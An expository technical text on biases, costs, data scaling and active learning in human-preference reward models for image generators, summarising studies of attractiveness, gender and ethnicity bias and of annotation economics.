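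An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger or the image cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs. They used HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in each of two collections. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores (0.35²), and some of that may come from HPSv3 fairly giving better photographs higher scores.

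ImageReward's low correlation is consistent with the idea that instructions affect the bias. The correlation disappeared when detailed captions replaced the neutral prompt, while the other four models still favoured attractive faces. But ImageReward also had different annotators, training images and backbone, any of which could explain the difference. The experiment with 47 participants is better evidence because it varied only the wording. In that experiment, the fidelity wording reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

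### What the bias does to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore. They tracked the results with a separate network trained on people's attractiveness labels. In both cases, the average attractiveness of the faces rose during training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

They also tested whether the reward could override an explicit request. Reward-based noise optimization (ReNO) adjusts the starting noise to raise the reward and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α at first produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 adjustments with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average was 0.87. The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although the new images contradicted the prompt. For SDXL-Turbo,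 which followed the prompt less closely to begin with, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

In a smaller run with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

### Correcting the score after training

An engineer can reduce the bias without retraining the reward model. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score $S$ according to the estimated attractiveness $A$ of the face:

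$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

If a reward model favours attractive faces, $\beta_0$ is negative. With $\beta_0 = -2$, for example, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.4 loses 0.8, so the more attractive face gives up a one-point advantage. To choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, they minimize

$$\lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The squared difference keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one can learn about a face's corrected score from its attractiveness, and is zero when the two are independent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between staying close to the original scores and removing their dependence on attractiveness.

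A correction for attractiveness bias was fitted on 1,000 generated faces from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000 from each. Across four reward models, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

The method is cheap, but it relies on the network that estimates attractiveness. That network matches yes/no labels on celebrity photographs only 81% of the time, and it has learned its own annotators' idea of beauty. It may also confuse a plain face with a badly drawn one. A melted jaw makes the face less attractive and the image worse, so the correction would restore some of the points that the reward model rightly deducted. Mannering and colleagues did not test whether the corrected scores match careful judgments of quality more closely, or what a generator trained on them would produce.

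They also argue that attractiveness should affect the score when the prompt asks for it. The formula does not take the prompt into account, so a working system would need to recognize such requests and leave the score unchanged.

### Gender and ethnicity

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to see what else reward models change in pictures of people. They gave three generators prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", with no request for sexual content or exposed skin, and ran a classifier for sexual content on the images before and after optimization. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that the classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

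To test for racial bias, researchers searched for starting noise that made a generator draw a non-White person, such as an Asian woman, when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then optimized the noise and classified the face again. After optimization with HPS, the family of reward models that includes HPSv2, the classifier labelled 89.2% of these people White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

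Some of this drift could come from the generators. A generator that usually draws White doctors may return to that default after any change to the carefully chosen noise. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues changed the noise to lower the reward instead of raising it, non-White faces mostly remained non-White. This suggests that the rewards caused much of the drift. The classifier is a weaker part of the evidence because it relies on CLIP and may share errors with reward models built on CLIP.

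Reward models were also tested on sets of matched images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Scores for occupations tended to follow US employment statistics, with men scoring higher in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of female-dominated jobs, while women did not score higher in male-dominated ones.

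*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender bias from the original ratings to the finished generator. The study first looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic, so these counts are weak evidence of bias among the raters.

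Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women doing the same things and scored the images against a prompt that didn't mention gender. CLIP scored the images of women 0.07 standard deviations higher, while HPSv2.0, which is CLIP after training on HPDv2, scored the images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher.

Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned a video generator on several reward models, two of which were deliberately biased. They built these two from 2.94 million pairs in which either the man always won or the woman always won, along with ordinary pairs from HPDv2. The table converts their published scores into the share of men in the videos.

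| Reward model used for training | Average score advantage (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | men, 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | women, 0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | women, 0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | men, 1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | women, 0.74 | 65% |

The direction of each reward model's bias predicts the direction in which the generator changes, but the size of the bias poorly predicts the size of the change. HPSv2.1 shifted the generator further towards depicting women than the model that Cai and colleagues built for that purpose, although HPSv2.1's measured bias was only about a seventh as large. An audit of scores alone can therefore miss a large effect on a generator.

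Cai and colleagues suggest correcting a biased generator with a reward model that has the opposite bias. This reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%. However, engineers have to decide what the right share is, and a correction suited to one generator could overcorrect a more balanced one.

Their results on ethnicity are harder to interpret because the published scores seem to depend on how many ethnic groups appeared in the videos, and that number fell during training. They report that training with HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people. But when converted back into shares, the scores imply that White people made up about 89% of the people in the videos before training and about 93% afterwards.

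The two studies also report conflicting results for HPS. On Cai and colleagues' test images, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest average score of seven groups, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The studies used different images and prompts, and may have tested different versions of HPS.

### Skin tone in real and generated faces

Mingyang Xu found that the choice of test images can change the apparent direction of a bias. Xu altered only the lightness of the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces generated by SDXL, giving seven versions of each face, including the original. Xu then scored the images with the LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

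On the generated faces, the LAION predictor scored darker skin higher. When it picked the best of four versions, its choices were about 26 degrees darker than random ones on a standard skin-tone scale, or roughly one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On the real faces, the difference was 0.2 degrees, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original photograph scored close to the highest, and both lighter and darker versions scored lower.

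As a control, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. Scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore fell about as much as they had for changes to the skin. Both therefore seem to penalize changes to any part of a photograph. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, though the name doesn't always fit, since PickScore gave higher scores to heavily blurred photographs.

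Xu's results do not show that reward models are neutral about skin tone. On the real faces, PickScore's choices were still 3.2 degrees darker than random ones, and HPSv2's were 4.3 degrees lighter. On the generated faces, HPSv2's choices were 14.3 degrees darker than random ones.

These results also do not contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues, as Xu acknowledges. Lightening a Black man's skin in a photograph does not make him look like a White man, because hair and facial features also matter. Abdel Magid and colleagues had rejected skin tone as a measure of race, partly because lighting affects it strongly. Xu's edits isolate a single cause but cover only a small part of what people perceive as race. Matched sets of different faces cover much more, but the faces can also differ in earrings, backgrounds or how well the generator drew them.

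Xu attributes the gap between real and generated faces to the way SDXL renders skin and treats the result on generated faces as mainly an artifact. Alternatively, many of the SDXL faces may have been too bright to begin with, so darkening improved them. Either way, reward models score generated images during training. Even if the LAION predictor scores darker skin higher only in SDXL's images, it can still change which of those images engineers keep. Audits therefore need real photographs to identify the cause of a bias and images from the generator in question to measure its effect.

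They also need control edits like Xu's, because a penalty for editing can be mistaken for a penalty on whatever the edit changed. A general editing penalty probably doesn't explain the results on attractiveness, because Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look both more and less attractive, and such a penalty would have lowered the scores of both versions.

Xu's audit also shows that testing pairs of groups separately can mislead. Seven ethnic groups give 21 possible pairs. The largest difference for the LAION predictor looked significant when tested by itself (p = 0.014), but not in a test of all seven groups together. Only HPSv2 still showed reliable differences between groups after Xu corrected for the number of tests.

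### When annotators lack the cultural context

Some images are hard to judge without local knowledge. The machine translations that ImageReward's annotators received could lose a prompt's meaning, and an annotator who didn't know a Western style could take it for a mistake. Xu and colleagues wrote that ratings could reach a consensus "especially when associated with objective criteria and social ethics". But social ethics differ between countries, so annotators elsewhere might agree on a different set of images as harmful.

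A test on images of Southeast Asia suggests that reward models can do worse than guessing outside the cultures best represented in their training data. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model to filter training data for the region. They drew 500 pairs of images from SEA-VL, a collection of culturally relevant images rated by people. In each pair, one image had a higher average rating, and they counted how often each reward model also scored that image higher.

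| Reward model | Agreement with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| VisionReward | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% |

All four figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about ±4.4 points, so VisionReward's result could be due to chance, but the other three probably are not. Choosing the image that HPSv2 scored lower would have matched people's ratings on roughly six pairs in ten.

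Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. A tie between two scores counted as an error, which could lower the result for a model that gives only a few different scores. The paper also does not say that the two images in a pair came from the same prompt. Reward models such as ImageReward learn only from images that share a prompt, so nothing in their training makes scores for different prompts comparable. Comparing scores across prompts could easily bring agreement down to 50%, but it doesn't explain the fall to 38%. Agreement may have fallen that far because the models gave higher scores to polished images that got the region's food, clothes or buildings wrong.

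Cahyawijaya and colleagues still chose UnifiedReward as their filter because it was much faster than VisionReward. If its errors on these pairs are typical, a filter like this would tend to discard the regional images that people rate more highly.

### One standard of taste or several

In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025), Wenqi Marshall Guo and colleagues object to a single standard of beauty. As Mannering and colleagues summarise the argument, reward models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions, which limits what users can make even when they explicitly ask for such images. The problem is partly due to design. Xu and colleagues list images that deviate from "average or mainstream human preference" among the faults that ImageReward should help to correct, but an artist who wants an ugly or unsettling picture deviates from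 that preference on purpose.

Training can also turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose that 60% of people prefer evening light to flat light in otherwise identical pictures, which gives the evening picture a Bradley–Terry score 0.41 points higher. In theory, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of evening light by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original generator. A generator that started with an even split would produce evening light 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the figure rises to 98%, and the 40% of people who prefer flat light would hardly ever get it by default.

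Hiring artists as raters would help only if their tastes differ from the public's in the right way. We can't tell from HPSv3's data whether they do, because the entrance exam for annotators excluded candidates who often disagreed with the professional artists. A direct test would have artists and lay people rate the same pairs of images. If the two groups differ systematically, an artist and a lay person should disagree more often than two artists or two lay people do.

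A common reply to Guo and colleagues is that developers need not settle on one standard. They could train several reward models for different purposes, or one that adapts to each user:

$$r_u(x, c) = r(x, c) + d_u(x, c)$$

Here $r$ is a shared score for image $x$ and prompt $c$, and $d_u$ is a personal adjustment that the model learns from the choices of user $u$. This adjustment would help in the evening light example, where people want different things. Cai and colleagues also showed, with two deliberately biased reward models, that developers can steer one generator in opposite directions by changing the preference data.

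Personal scores are less useful when a reward model overrides the prompt. An illustrator may want a beautiful face for one job and an ugly one for the next, and only the prompt specifies which. A stronger reward for matching the prompt would probably help more. Personal scores also do little to correct biases that nearly everyone has. If most people rank attractive faces higher even when they are trying to judge image quality, a reward model trained on one user's choices will probably learn the same bias.

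## What ratings cost and what additional ratings buy

A separate reward model for each purpose or group of users needs its own ratings, and few teams publish what theirs cost. A simple formula gives a rough figure:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \cdot v \cdot s}{3600} \cdot w + F$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $v$ the votes per pair, $s$ the seconds per vote, $w$ the hourly pay and $F$ the cost of recruitment, training and inspection. At 10 seconds a vote, annotators would need 2,500 hours to give 100,000 pairs nine votes each.

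### Wages, rating times and overheads

Wu and colleagues report that HPSv2's contract annotators earned 20 yuan an hour (about $2.90 at the time) and their checkers 25 yuan (about $3.60), although according to a datasheet in the same paper, the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay. Xu and colleagues say only that ImageReward's contract workers earned "legal market prices".

The choice of rater can change the cost about fiftyfold. The 2,500 hours would cost about $7,000 at 20 yuan an hour, $37,500 at an assumed $15 an hour, and $375,000 at an assumed $150 an hour for a pathologist.

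The 10 seconds are also an assumption, but a realistic one for a simple choice between two images. Ma and colleagues publish voting times for two pairs from HPDv3. Nine people averaged 9.56 seconds each on one pair, and 19 people averaged 5.74 seconds on the other. The second pair took more time in total (109 seconds against 86) because more people voted on it. ImageReward's procedure is slower, since annotators score every image before ranking them. If each prompt took five minutes, which is a guess, the 8,878 prompts would have taken 740 hours, or about 19 seconds for one person's judgment of each pair.

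Recruitment can be a large part of the total cost. Each applicant for HPSv2 ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. At that rate, the team would have needed about 82 applicants to hire 50 annotators, and those applicants would have ranked 24,600 groups. The finished training set contains 107,515 rankings, so the hiring test may have taken nearly a quarter as much work as the training data. Inspection adds less, raising the wage bill by about 18% if there are seven checkers for every 50 annotators and everyone works the same hours.

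HPSv3's entrance exam was much cheaper, at 20 pairs per candidate. Even if all 20 professional artists had judged all 600 pairs behind the exam, they would have needed about 33 hours between them at 10 seconds a pair. Paying artists to set a standard costs far less than paying them to label the whole dataset.

These figures allow rough estimates for two whole datasets:

- **HPDv2.** If each ranking of four images took a minute, the training set cost about $5,000 in annotators' wages. Wu and colleagues collected the data over 80 days in 2023. Even if all 57 contractors had worked 40 hours a week throughout, their wages would have come to about $77,000, or less than 10 cents per comparison.
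- **HPDv3.** At least nine people voted on each of the 652,000 pairs that passed the confidence filter. At the two published average times, that is 9,400 to 15,600 hours, or $27,000 to $45,000 at HPSv2's rates. The pairs that failed the filter would add to this.

Filtering for agreement makes difficult pairs especially expensive. Under the simplified rule of eight matching votes out of nine, each surviving pair requires about 24 votes if 78% of people prefer the same image, and nearly 130 if only 60% do.

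### More votes or more pairs

Collecting nine votes on each of 100,000 pairs takes as long as collecting one vote on each of 900,000 pairs. For training, single votes on more pairs are probably better if images cost almost nothing, because random errors cancel over many pairs and the network sees nine times as many images. A test set needs repeated votes because each label has to be reliable.

For training too, the price of images can make asking several people about the same pair a cheaper way to improve the labels than adding new pairs. Suppose a commercial generator charges 3 cents per image. The images for 100,000 pairs then cost $6,000 and those for 900,000 pairs cost $54,000, while the votes cost about $7,000 in either case.

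Computing time cost little for the older reward models. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, which would cost under $20 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

### What extra ratings bought

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on subsets of their data and measured its preference accuracy on the same test set each time. The first row of the table shows BLIP and CLIP without training on preferences.

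| Training prompts | BLIP backbone | CLIP backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.76% | 54.82% |
| 1,000 | 63.07% | – |
| 2,000 | 63.18% | – |
| 4,000 | 64.71% | 61.87% |
| 8,000 | 65.14% | 62.98% |

The first 1,000 prompts raised BLIP's accuracy by 5.3 points, and the next 7,000 raised it by another 2.1. Xu and colleagues call the effect of more data significant and expect further gains. But the margin of error on this test set is between ±1.2 and ±4.3 points, so the gains from individual increases in data are too small to interpret, and even the 2.1-point gain is uncertain.

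A reward model with a BLIP backbone trained on 1,000 prompts did as well as one with a CLIP backbone trained on 8,000, so the choice of backbone mattered about as much as an eightfold increase in data.

If accuracy kept rising by 0.7 points with each doubling of the number of prompts, ImageReward would need about a million prompts to reach 70%. At the original pace of 8,878 prompts in two months, annotation would take 19 years. Disagreement among annotators might also keep accuracy below 70%, however many prompts they rated.

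A much larger experiment measures the effect on a trained generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses votes from Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard. The researchers saved copies of a reward model at four points during training and used each copy, along with automatic checks, to fine-tune FLUX.2. An AI judge compared each fine-tuned generator with the original on 1,000 prompts.

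| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 votes. The remaining 5.5 million votes added 3.5 points, only slightly more than the margin of error of about ±3 points on each figure. Each figure also comes from a single training run and is for the best of five saved generators.

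The weak result at 10,000 votes may be poor evidence of how much a reward model can learn from a small dataset. The model processed about 1,000 pairs per update, so it had been updated only about ten times after 10,000 votes. A team with 10,000 ratings would normally go through them several times and adjust the learning rate. Because the experiment varied the amount of training along with the amount of data, it probably exaggerates the benefit of the first 100,000 votes.

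Studies of language models can measure the effect of additional ratings more cleanly because their labels are free. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a large reward model in place of annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. A square-root-logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but flattens steadily, fitted the gains well across model sizes. Image ratings may not follow the same curve, since consistent labels from one network are easier to learn from than the ratings of a crowd.

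### Better data or a larger backbone

HPSv3 improved on earlier reward models with more recent data and a vision-language model in place of CLIP. Ma and colleagues trained three backbones under the same conditions and tested them on pairs from HPDv3. CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.9%.

The larger model may have won only because the 2-billion-parameter model trained badly, perhaps with settings better suited to a larger network. On ImageReward's test set, the smaller model scored 57.9%, barely above the 57.1% that CLIP achieves with no preference training, and it did worse than CLIP on the other three.

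The paper also has results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPDv2 alone. Together with HPSv2, which is CLIP trained on HPDv2, they show what each change does by itself. These are the accuracies on HPDv3:

| Backbone | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on HPSv3's data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Changing only the backbone raised accuracy by 1.3 points, changing only the data lowered it by 1.8, and changing both raised it by 11.6. The new data seem to contain distinctions that CLIP could not learn, at least with these settings. Resolution may be one reason, since HPSv2 shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while HPSv3 works at about 448 by 448, where a malformed hand or garbled lettering is easier to see.

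The HPSv3 paper gives two sizes for its data because the training set is a mixture. HPDv3 has 1.17 million pairs, while the training set has 1.52 million, including 470,000 from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. Removing those leaves 1.05 million, about 120,000 fewer than HPDv3. The comparison is therefore between one older dataset and a mixture of new votes and parts of three older datasets.

With the older datasets, the larger backbone made almost no difference. Here each dataset's original reward model and the 7-billion-parameter model learned from that dataset alone, and the test pairs came from the same source:

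| Dataset | Original reward model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| HPDv2 | 83.3% | 82.3% |

(The two Pick-a-Pic figures may treat ties differently.)

Adding data from elsewhere did not help much on ImageReward's test set either. HPSv3 was trained on more than ten times as many pairs as the 7-billion-parameter model in the first row, yet scored only 1.3 points higher, at 66.8%. Such a small gain would be expected if disagreement among ImageReward's annotators accounts for most of the remaining errors. A team planning to buy more ratings or a larger backbone should first measure how often its annotators agree on the test pairs.

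The size of the reward model may still matter to the generator it trains. *RewardDance*, a ByteDance study (Jie Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), tested reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. It used each one to fine-tune two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether the images showed the main elements of 240 prompts; the maximum score was 100.

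| Reward model parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs like its training data | 64.7% | 69.4% | 65.4% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev (67.0 before training) | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 (74.1 before training) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

A 2-billion-parameter reward model achieved most of the improvement for FLUX.1-dev. Seedream 3.0 gained little from the two smallest models but over ten points from the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on familiar pairs but produced a better version of Seedream. The ByteDance team concludes that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better indicates a reward model's value. That is plausible, because a generator in training soon makes images unlike the rated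 ones, but the conclusion rests on only five reward models. With 240 prompts, differences of a point or two could also be noise.

A larger reward model requires more computing time but no more annotation. It has to score every image during fine-tuning, so the extra computing is repeated for each generator, whereas one set of ratings can train any number of reward models.

### How ratings age

Older reward models do much worse on HPDv3, which includes recent generators, than on HPDv2, whose newest is Stable Diffusion 2.0:

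| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, HPDv2 only | 82.3% | 66.6% | 15.7 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 8.5 |

Much of this drop must come from differences between the two test sets, so it doesn't measure how quickly ratings go out of date. CLIP's accuracy fell by 16.5 points even though it had no ratings that could age. HPSv3's accuracy also fell, although its training data came from the same collection as the test.

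The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because they share a backbone. The model fell by 15.7 points when trained only on HPDv2's ratings and by 8.5 when trained on the newer mixture, so the newer data removed a little under half of the fall. That improvement isn't due only to the data's age, because the new ratings also came from the same annotators as the test labels, under the same instructions, and included professional-looking photographs, which HPDv2 lacks.

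HPSv2's accuracy on its own test set depends strongly on which generators are compared, even when they date from the same period. It picked the image that people preferred in 98.8% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but in only 72.0% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Even at publication, its overall score would have been more than ten points lower on a test made up entirely of close matches.

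Some pairs of images are hard for the reward model but not for people. Annotators agreed about equally often when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with VQ-Diffusion (82.4%) and with VQGAN+CLIP (81.9%), but the reward model HPSv2 was right 90.3% of the time in the first comparison and 70.5% in the second. VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by adjusting it until CLIP gives it a high score, so a reward model built on CLIP probably overrates the result. Neither VQ-Diffusion nor VQGAN+CLIP was in the training data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

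HPDv3 may contain many pairs of this second kind. Ma and colleagues say its labels meet a 90% agreement threshold. If that holds for the test pairs, people found most of them easy, and HPSv3's 23% error rate is largely due to the model. Older reward models may have relied on cues that no longer separate good images from bad ones. For example, when one generator draws the requested objects and the other does not, a rough check against the prompt is enough to choose between their images. That check doesn't help when both generators draw everything requested, which would explain why CLIP does no better than guessing.

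To measure the ageing of ratings properly, researchers would need the same annotators to rate images from old and new generators under the same rules, with the old and new pairs matched for how often annotators agree on them. If a reward model trained only on the old images were then less accurate on the new pairs, the drop would measure how much its ratings had aged.

Wu and colleagues promised to update HPDv2 with new ratings if HPSv2's scores stopped matching human preferences for new generators. An update can reuse old ratings, as HPSv3's training set does with 250,000 pairs from HPDv2. Old ratings can also help train newer generators. In 2026, the Arena researchers used PickScore, trained on choices from 2023, in place of their own reward model. With the same automatic checks, the fine-tuned FLUX.2 still beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons.

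### Choices that nobody is paid to make

Three of the datasets above use comparisons that people make anyway when using an image generator. Pick-a-Pic grew to 968,965 choices by 6,394 people, about 150 each. When a user picks one of two images, the app replaces the rejected one and the user chooses again, so each further choice needs only one new image.

Kirstain and colleagues had no hiring test, but they had users log in with a Google or Discord account and banned those who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. They also capped the number of choices per person and raised the cap from time to time.

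Kirstain and colleagues could not control which prompts people typed. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples come from prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these are only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. The half a million choices are therefore less varied than they appear. To reduce the effect of this repetition, Kirstain's team weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs. For the test set they took 500 prompts from 500 different users, with one choice from each. This keeps a few frequent users from dominating the result, but with only 500 choices the margin of error is about ±4 points, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the researchers' friends and colleagues could be due to chance.

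When a Midjourney user picks one image out of four, the choice gives three preference pairs but doesn't rank the three rejected images. Ma and colleagues used 150,000 such pairs. All four images come from the same generator, so they are likely to be closer in quality than the images in most HPDv3 pairs. But only one user judges each set of four, and that user may pick an image because it is the easiest to edit or the most promising start for another attempt.

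The Arena corpus is the largest of the three, with about 5 million votes on more than 100 generators between April 2025 and June 2026, or roughly 12,000 votes a day. At 10 seconds a vote, paid annotators would need about 13,900 hours to match it, which would cost $40,000 at HPSv2's wages or $208,000 at $15 an hour. New generators join the site as they come out, so the ratings stay current without a separate annotation project. The ratings are still not entirely free, because 10 million images would cost $300,000 at the assumed 3 cents each.

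Before training, the Arena researchers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, but they do not explain how they identified the careless voters. The rule they used affects whose tastes the reward model learns. Removing people who vote within a second mostly removes noise, but removing people who often disagree with the majority would also remove minority tastes.

A team that pays annotators can choose who rates the images and what standard they apply. It can tell them to put correct anatomy ahead of beauty, give them examples and dismiss those who ignore the rules. Visitors to a website apply their own standards, so their votes can't replace a pathologist's judgment of a medical image, however many there are. But if the goal is to please the people who use a generator, their own choices are the most direct evidence available.

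For general-purpose images, the practical difference between ratings from screened workers and ratings from unpaid users seems small. ImageReward has roughly 130,000 training pairs, rated by screened contract workers who followed a detailed manual. Pick-a-Pic has more than four times as many, rated by unpaid users with no manual. When Ma and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on one older dataset at a time, its accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.4% with ImageReward, 64.9% with Pick-a-Pic and 66.6% with HPDv2. Neither ImageReward's stricter procedure nor Pick-a-Pic's larger volume gave a decisive advantage on images new to both.

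It is also unclear how much the Arena votes improve on Pick-a-Pic's. The AI judge that preferred the Arena-trained FLUX.2 to the original in 64.2% of comparisons preferred the PickScore-trained version to the original in 58.1%. A second AI judge reversed the order, preferring the Arena version in 56.1% of comparisons and the PickScore version in 61.1%. Only one judge therefore scored the Arena version higher, even though its reward model had a far larger backbone and nearly ten times as many votes, collected more recently.

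Human votes under controlled conditions could settle such a comparison at little cost. HPSv2's test set has ten rankings for each of 400 groups of images, which give 15,300 pairs, each judged ten times. At an assumed five minutes per ranking, annotators would need about 330 hours to produce that many rankings. This would cost less than $1,000 at the published wage, or about $5,000 at $15 an hour. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of what 5 million paid votes would cost.

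## Active learning: choosing which images to have rated

Many of the ratings in a large dataset only confirm what the reward model already predicts. If a model is 99% sure that people will prefer a sharp photograph to a melted one, nine more votes on that pair will hardly change it. Active learning tries to avoid paying for such labels by letting the current model choose which examples people should label next. It works in a loop:

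1. Annotators label a small random set of pairs, and engineers train a first reward model on the labels.
2. The model makes a prediction for every pair in a large unlabelled pool, and a selection rule uses these predictions to estimate how much each label would add.
3. Annotators label the pairs with the highest estimates.
4. Engineers retrain the model on all the labels so far and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

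Xu and colleagues selected varied prompts for ImageReward once, before any images had been rated, so the reward model's errors could not guide the selection.

### Predictive uncertainty and information

The simplest selection rule takes the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, because these are the pairs whose labels are most informative under the Bradley–Terry model. If $p$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the first image, one label carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about the gap between the two images' scores. This is 0.25 units for a pair predicted at 50% and 0.09 for one predicted at 90%, so annotators would have to label almost three pairs at 90% to add as much information as one at 50%. The difference arises because a small change in the score gap affects how people are likely to vote much more near 50% than at 90%.

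Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same idea to a whole reward model. They treat most of the network as fixed. It turns each prompt and output into a list of features $\phi$, and the score is a weighted sum of those features. The information that a set of labelled pairs carries about the weights is then

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^\top$$

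Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a pair of images, it depends on the predicted chance that a rater prefers one of them and on how far apart their features are. If the features are 1 unit apart and the prediction is 50%, the total information is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1², or 0.25. If they are 2 units apart and the prediction is 90%, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2², or 0.36, so the more predictable pair is more informative. Two nearly identical images also get a prediction close to 50%, but comparing them provides almost no information because their features barely differ.

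To choose several pairs at once, Shen and colleagues look for the set that maximises the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which is called D-optimal design. Suppose an untrained model predicts 50% for each of three pairs. In two of them the images differ by one unit in colour, and in the third by one unit in anatomy. Labelling both colour pairs gives a determinant of 0.5 × 0 = 0, because neither label gives information about anatomy. Labelling one colour pair and the anatomy pair gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so that combination is chosen.

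### Ignorance or an even split

A prediction of 50% can mean that the model has seen too little data to judge, or that it has seen plenty and people really are evenly divided. An ensemble can help to tell these apart. Engineers train several reward models on the same labels, usually from different random starting points, and compare their predictions. With $K$ models and an average prediction of $\bar{p}$, the expected information from a label is

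$$U = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the unpredictability of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. It is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split.

Suppose one model predicts a probability of 0.9 and another predicts 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information expected from a label, which would be good evidence about which model is right. If both models predict 0.5, the average is again 0.5, but the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because a label can't help distinguish between models that make the same prediction.

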